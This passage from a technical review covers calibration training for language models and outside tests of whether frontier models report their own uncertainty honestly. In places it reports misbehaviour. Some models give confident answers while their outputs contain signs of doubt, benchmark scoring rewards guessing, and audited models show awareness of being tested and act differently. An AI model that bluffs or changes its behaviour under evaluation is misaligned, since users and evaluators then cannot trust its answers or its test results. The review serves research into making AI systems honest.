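|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195, 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.024, 64.1% | 0.090, 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 43.4% | 0.060 | 0.038, 44.8% | 0.047, 60.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 62.1% | 0.067 | 0.054, 66.1% | 0.099, 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 63.3% | 0.080 | 0.065, 65.1% | 0.098, 83.0% |

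The main version is no less accurate than the original chat model, but in this table it scores 15 to 19 points lower than the version trained for more accuracy. That gap nearly disappeared on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data. There, the two versions were within about 1.4 points of each other for every model. The large gain was probably specific to the three tests that supplied the training questions, so a developer who expects other questions would lose little accuracy by choosing the main version.

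Temperature scaling also did better on ARC-Challenge than one would expect from the table. It matched the main version for Llama and beat it for Vicuna, but did much worse for Olmo 2, with an ECE of 0.116 against 0.023. So fitting a temperature and testing it on a second task is worthwhile before doing more training.

Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a theory in which a model above some threshold of accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. This limits what their training can achieve, but it doesn't rule out low ECE at high accuracy, because a model of any accuracy can reach an ECE of zero as Model A did in the first section.

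They report no AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown. The best indirect evidence is Xie and colleagues' experiment, in which supervised training on marked judgments raised AUROC in a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Adding confidence to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can make the reward depend on confidence. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence c after its answer, and pay

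$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

A model gets no reward for giving a deliberately wrong answer and correctly stating 0% confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.25 on average.

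A logarithmic penalty would fail here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for any proper scoring rule whose penalty has a suitable upper limit.

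On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, with accuracy of 62.1% against 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. The ordinary model's answer probability had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, but on the six other tests its AUROC was 0.60, against 0.68 for RLCR. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

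The case for RLCR is weaker on maths, where its AUROC was 0.67, against 0.78 for a separate predictor. The loss of accuracy also varies between models. Lee and Lee found that RLCR scored 2 points below ordinary RLVR on maths with Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 points below it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They reduced the second gap to about 3 points by also asking for the model's confidence in its reasoning. They penalised that confidence when the answer was wrong, and penalised any mismatch between the two confidence scores when the answer was right. This reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model would maximise its expected reward by reporting 40% confidence in an answer that had a 50% chance of being right.

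A fall in ECE after such training may mean only that the model has learned its average success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, with four versions of a calibration reward. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate was 0.057. A constant prediction of 0.057 would have had an ECE near zero. AUROC in the early steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, so the agent had learned more than its average success rate, but this couldn't be determined from ECE alone.

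### When calibration improves but ranking doesn't

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through RLCR training. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't improve. The model had adjusted its typical confidence without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, the finished model's AUROC averaged 0.824 over eight sets of maths problems, compared with 0.719 for the original model. This could be consistent with the lack of improvement during the run if the two measurements used different problems. A developer should therefore save checkpoints during training and compare them by AUROC as well as ECE.

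Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence scores a model gives before training starts. In three open models, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so it gets little practice with low scores. If the model states value i with probability π_i and that value earns an average reward u_i, the gradient for its score in the network is

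$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where J is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 50% in the other one. The gradient towards 50% is then about 0.002. If it stated each value half the time, the gradient would be about 0.051, or 25 times larger.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. They then draw equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0%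 or 100%. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination also raised accuracy by nearly two points over RLCR alone. CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five confidence-based rewards in the study. By itself, it greatly improved ECE on unfamiliar tests but made the ranking worse, so it isn't a substitute for the reinforcement learning that follows.

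### Differentiable readouts and semantic agreement

Two more recent methods avoid training a written number through its reward. The readout by Fan and colleagues reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, H and L, and computes

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

at a fixed place after the answer. Training pushes c towards a target by squared error, again halfway between the response's own result and the success rate on that question. Because c is a smooth function of the weights, the training procedure can calculate how each weight should change to bring c closer to the target. With a sampled number, it can only try values and see what they earn.

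With the readout, the most confident 80% of maths answers were right 96.2% of the time, against 91.0% for RLCR. Some of this advantage comes from higher overall accuracy, since the method also gives more weight to surprising results when training the answers. RLCR would also have done somewhat better with an average over its confidence digits, which raised its AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852. The readout provided 372 distinct thresholds for accepting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR's stated confidence.

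Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train agreement among samples instead. The model writes eight answers to each question. A right answer earns the usual point plus a bonus equal to the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus equal to the share that disagree with it. Training therefore discourages the repeated errors that make agreement a poor warning of mistakes.

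Suppose three of the eight answers are right, four repeat the same error and one contains a different error. Each right answer gets a bonus of 2/7, each repeated error gets 4/7 and the isolated error gets 1. With the point for correctness added, the right answers score highest only while the weight on the bonus is below 1.4. Yu and colleagues raise that weight during training, from below the weight on correctness to above it, so a developer should watch accuracy towards the end of the run.

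For a Llama model, the method raised average AUROC on four question-answering tests to 0.834, from 0.767 with ordinary RLVR, when agreement was measured in the same way for both methods. Gains for Qwen and Mistral were similar. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 1 to 4 points. Yu and colleagues also report a large advantage over RLCR, but they scored RLCR by its stated confidence and their own method by agreement, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the choice of signal.

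The choice between the two methods depends partly on how much computation each answer takes. The readout needs one response per question, whereas agreement needs several. The readout can also, in principle, flag an error that the model makes every time. But Fan and colleagues tested the readout on maths and code, and Yu and colleagues tested agreement on short factual answers, so we don't know which works better on the same task.

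### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Data needed | Cost | Effect on calibration | Effect on separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 500 to 1,000 marked answers | Minutes, with no retraining | Often large, but may not carry over to new tasks | None if it preserves order |
| Averaging over possible digits | None | Access to token probabilities | Small | AUROC up by 0.01 to 0.12 on maths |
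| Separate predictor | About 1,000 marked answers, preferably from varied tasks | A short training run and extra computation per answer | Good on familiar questions | Often good on familiar questions, sometimes near chance elsewhere |
| Label smoothing, focal loss or mixup | The fine-tuning set | A new fine-tuning run | ECE on ARC-Challenge from 17% to between 11% and 15% | Not measured in that comparison |
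| Flat-minima training | The fine-tuning set | A new and usually slower run | ECE on ARC-Challenge from 17% to 13% | Better in image classifiers |
| Early anchor | The fine-tuning set and held-out questions for choosing the anchor | A new run and a saved early model | ECE on ARC-Challenge from 17% to 4% | Not measured for right and wrong answers |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 3,000 questions with answers | A short run on the finished model | ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 | Not measured |
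| RLCR | Questions with checkable answers | A full reinforcement learning run, with 0 to 7 points of accuracy lost | Large | Usually better than ordinary RLVR's stated confidence, but may not improve as the run goes on |
| CalibSFT before RLCR | 50 responses per training question | Extra sampling and fine-tuning | ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086, compared with RLCR alone | AUROC on maths from 0.824 to 0.863 |
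| Differentiable readout | Questions with checkable answers | A full run with modified training code | Better than RLCR on maths | Fewer errors among accepted maths answers |
| Semantic-agreement reward | Questions with reference answers | A full run, then several samples per question in use | Average ECE down by 0.08 to 0.15 compared with RLVR | Average AUROC up by 0.06 to 0.09 compared with RLVR |

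## Judging the honesty of frontier models from outside

Most of the tests described so far need a model's weights, its token probabilities or a series of its checkpoints. People outside the company that built a frontier model usually have only its replies. When such a model gives a wrong answer with full confidence, it may have no error signal for that question, or it may have one and leave it out of the reply. Only the second case is dishonest in the usual sense, because someone who unknowingly repeats a textbook's mistake is wrong but not dishonest.

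### Having no signal and not reporting one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement shows that the model's output distribution contained evidence that it didn't know the date, but none of the three replies expressed uncertainty. Asking the same question repeatedly would not, however, have exposed Gemma 3 27B's mistake about Walter Matthau's first film.

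Disagreement among a model's answers still isn't proof that it withheld something. The model writes each reply without seeing the others, so to report its doubt it would have to predict how much its answers would vary. In a stronger test, the tester asks each question normally, then asks it again in a new conversation with a penalty for wrong answers. If the model now declines mainly the questions it got wrong before, it could have flagged those errors the first time. The Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested showed this kind of inconsistency, often declining questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

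For some facts, a model has nothing to report. Kalai and colleagues prove this for pretrained models by treating a model as a detector of its own falsehoods. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The detector accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test set is half true statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half random falsehoods. If the detector is wrong on a fraction d of this test set, the model's own rate of false statements satisfies

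$$\text{err} \ge 2d - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

The proof starts from the fact that twice d equals the share of falsehoods the detector accepts plus the share of true statements it rejects. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces accepted falsehoods at least as often as their share of E. The total probability the model gives to rejected statements differs from the training distribution's by at most δ. Each rejected true statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and falsehoods account for the rest.

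For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the ratio of true to false answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny. If a well-calibrated model's probabilities misclassify 20% of the test set, at least about 40% of the birthdays it states will be false. These errors come from a missing signal, so the model need not be hiding anything. It can avoid them by saying "I don't know", but it needs an incentive to do so.

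### What an outsider can test

An outsider can check whether a model declines questions it would get wrong, whether its stated confidence is higher on right answers, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether its explanations help a reader spot errors. To check the first, the tester should ask every question twice, once with "I don't know" allowed and once with an answer required. If the model, when required to answer, gets the questions it declined right as often as the others, its declining doesn't indicate which questions it would get wrong.

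Combining the tests gives more information than any one of them:

| What happens on questions the model gets wrong | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers disagree, but each reply sounds sure | The outputs contain a signal that the replies don't express |
| The model declines if wrong answers cost points, but otherwise answers confidently | It can use the signal and doesn't normally report it |
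| Answers agree, sound sure and don't change when the penalty rises | No signal is visible from outside |
| The model says it is unsure, and says so less often when it is right | It reports at least part of its signal |

The third row doesn't show that the signal is absent, because a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't use. The experiments on preference training found such information with a probe, but an outsider can't fit a probe without access to the activations. From outside, it is therefore easier to support the claim that a closed model has a signal that its answers don't express than the claim that it has no signal.

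### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing in reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the public benchmarks developers compete on do the same. They compare language models to students taking an exam. A student who knows only that someone's birthday is in autumn earns no more for writing "sometime in autumn" than for leaving the answer blank. On most current benchmarks, a model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that knows as much but admits uncertainty.

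Kalai and colleagues think special tests for hallucination won't be enough, because the much more numerous ordinary benchmarks would still reward guessing. They want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

Their threshold rule tells the model how confident it has to be before it answers. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs

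$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. An answer with a chance c of being right then earns c − k(1 − c) on average, which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has 95% confidence on 60 of them, 60% on 20 and 5% on the other 20, so it would get 57, 12 and 1 right. Its score depends on how many it chooses to answer:

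| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| The 80 with at least 60% confidence | 69 | 11 | 69 | 58 | 36 |
| The 60 with 95% confidence | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 48 |

Without a penalty, the model does best by answering everything, including the 20 questions it will almost certainly get wrong. With a 3-point penalty, it should answer only the 60 it is most sure of.

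One objection is that right-or-wrong grading penalizes abstention but not expressions of doubt. If a grader checks only the final answer, a model can write "probably 3 July, but I'm guessing" and lose no points. This kind of grading explains why models rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains why they sound certain. Leng and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to confident wording, which seems a more direct cause of that certainty.

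The rule could also teach models to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty, and real users hardly ever mention one. To detect this, a benchmark would have to include questions without a stated threshold. Sometimes users also want a guess, such as when a programmer needs a list of possible causes for a bug. A guess is honest as long as the model labels it as one, so a benchmark that accepts only abstention when a model is in doubt would discourage some useful answers.

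Developers' choices must matter as well, because models that compete on the same benchmarks differ enormously in how often they decline.

### Current results on AA-Omniscience

The best-known measurements of this difference come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent AI testing firm, launched it with a score that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. This scoring is the threshold rule with a required confidence of 50%.

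The test also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering partially. The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate isn't the share of all the model's answers that are false.

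Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the "max" effort setting. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

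To compare these rates on equal terms, imagine that each model got 70 of 100 questions right:

| Rate | Wrong answers | Declined or partial | Share of full answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59%, as for GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 | 12 | 80% |
| 50%, as for Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 15 | 82% |
| 11%, as for Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 | 27 | 95% |
| 4%, as for Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 29 | 98% |

For a user who can't check the answers, the gap between 18 wrong answers and 1 is large. But the models' actual accuracies differ, and the ones that decline less often tend to know more or take more risks. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers in 100, or roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Carbon is right 58% of the time and wrong about 5%.

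The ranking of two models can depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got 10 more right than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong. Carbon leads by about 53 points to 46 when the penalty is 1 point. Argon would lead by about 29 to 16 if the penalty were 9 points, which corresponds to a required confidence of 90%. Their scores would be equal at a penalty of about 4 points, or a required confidence of 80%.

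### Why a low rate doesn't mean good calibration

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures how readily a model answers when it would be wrong. The formula contains no confidence score, so it can't show whether confidence matches accuracy. The calibrated model in the earlier example has a rate of 100% if it answers everything, 35% if it answers 80 questions and 7% if it answers 60. Its knowledge, calibration and AUROC are the same in all three cases, and only its threshold for answering differs.

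A model without any error signal can also get a low rate. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and declines half of them at random. On average, it gives 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so its rate is 15/65, or 23%. That is lower than the 35% of the calibrated model that answered 80 questions. Its accuracy is also low, however, so the rate needs to be read together with the number of right answers.

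Read that way, the results suggest that some recent models decline selectively. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, had an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, or about 40 wrong answers in 100 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a rate of 15% on the questions in use in September, or about 7 or 8 wrong answers. If the older model had declined at random until it attempted as few questions as Argon, it would have kept only about 33 right answers. Argon is a different model and may know more, but it is hard to see how it could give up so few right answers without some signal of its errors.

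The same September results show that the rate is a poor guide to overall performance. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, more than three times Argon's, but it was also right on 63% of the questions, and its net score was 43 to Argon's 42. Astra's additional attempts produced about 13 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones than Argon's. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, making those attempts was only slightly better than declining.

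The rate also can't separate bluffing from sincere error. It counts every wrong answer as a guess, even when a model has learned a false fact and repeats it consistently. Only repeating questions or changing the penalty could help tell the two apart.

### Whether an explanation helps a reader spot an error

A model's explanation may reveal a mistake even when the model states no doubt. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability. They ask a rater, a person or another language model, to judge whether an answer is right. They sort the answers into four groups by whether each answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. For each group, they measure how often a rater judges correctly with the explanation. The verifiability score is the average of these four rates, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

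Because the groups have equal weight, a rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, however accurate the model is.

The study followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through four stages: pretrained, fine-tuned, after DPO, and final. Three small commercial models served as raters, on 200 questions from each of five maths and knowledge tests. Accuracy rose sharply, by up to 56 percentage points for Tulu on school maths, but verifiability barely changed. On school maths, verifiability peaked after fine-tuning and fell after DPO.

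Most of that fall came from wrong answers. Some of Tulu's wrong answers had fooled a rater who saw no explanation. Raters who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of these after fine-tuning but only 60.2% after DPO. Zhu, Truong and colleagues suggest that DPO makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes cues that readers could have used to spot errors.

This is plausible, but the selection effect could also explain the fall, since the model may get different questions wrong at each stage. The samples are also small. If a checkpoint got 150 of the 200 questions right and its 50 errors were split evenly between the two wrong-answer groups, each group would have 25, and a fall of 11.5 points would be less than one standard error of the difference.

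The same caution applies to their comparison of seven finished models. The more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, again mostly because of their wrong answers. But stronger models make mistakes on harder questions, where a small model acting as the rater is more likely to be fooled.

Nineteen students took part in a separate check on 40 answers to competition maths problems. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped people who could already solve problems at that level. By contrast, when the language models had no room to reason for themselves, seeing an explanation raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

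On maths, comparing an explanation with the model's other attempts and rewriting it to mention any inconsistencies made errors easier to spot. The model's own samples therefore contained a warning that was missing from the original explanation. On factual questions, improvement required an external fact-checker, which suggests that the model often had no usable warning to give. Rewriting explanations in a different style or adding calibrated expressions of confidence didn't help. The study also cites Mayne and colleagues, who found that frontier models have some privileged knowledge of themselves that doesn't make their explanations easier to verify.

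### What developers' own figures add

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, but their published figures are hard to compare with independent ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later the same day. It also changed the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. On the independent benchmark AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate was about 50%. Both Astra rates could be accurate, since AA-Omniscience asks different questions and leaves right answers out of the denominator, but quoting either without its definition would be misleading.

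Two tests can even give opposite rankings of the same two models. On AA-Omniscience, the rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon. But *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says that Carbon makes about half as many unfounded claims as Argon and is more likely to point out the limits of its methods. Both could be true if Carbon attempts more short factual questions but is more careful in long tasks.

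A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts showed internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction. The audits used longer scenarios, so these percentages don't carry over to factual quizzes, but a bare trivia question does look a lot like an exam. A model that has learned to guess in exams might decline to answer more often in a normal conversation, and one that has learned that exams penalise guessing might decline less often.

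### Why these results can't show an effect of longer training

GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% in November on the same version of the test. The rate can rise without any new wrong answers, so this increase alone doesn't show that further training eroded the model's ability to recognise its errors. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, gets 17.5 wrong and declines 17.5. Its rate is 50%, because half the questions it didn't get right were answered wrongly. After further training, it correctly answers six of the questions it used to decline. It now has 71 right answers, the same 17.5 wrong ones and 11.5 declined, and its rate is 60%. This is the selection effect again, but with questions the model used to decline instead of errors it used to flag.

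The same quirk can affect a model's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and "non-hallucination" at 5% in its Intelligence Index. If non-hallucination is one minus the hallucination rate, a model with Fable 5.2's results that correctly answered one more question in 100, instead of declining it, would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.14 for its higher hallucination rate.

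Settings chosen after training also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Anthropic's products also sometimes pass a question to another model. At the launch of the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2's scores with a "default fallback", which suggests that some of the answers could come from a different model.

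The questions can change as well. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. A comparison between a September model and a November one could therefore reflect the new set of questions more than any change in the models.

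Two released models usually differ in their data, rewards and post-training as well as in how long they trained. Developers of frontier models don't publish checkpoints that differ only in training length, so outsiders can't isolate its effect even when they use identical questions and settings. Without releasing the weights, developers could give outside testers temporary access to an early and a late checkpoint from the same run, with the same prompt and effort setting and no fallback. The testers could first require an answer and a confidence score for every question, then repeat the questions with abstention allowed. Comparing the results would show whether the later checkpoint had become worse at ranking its answers by confidence or only more willing to give them.
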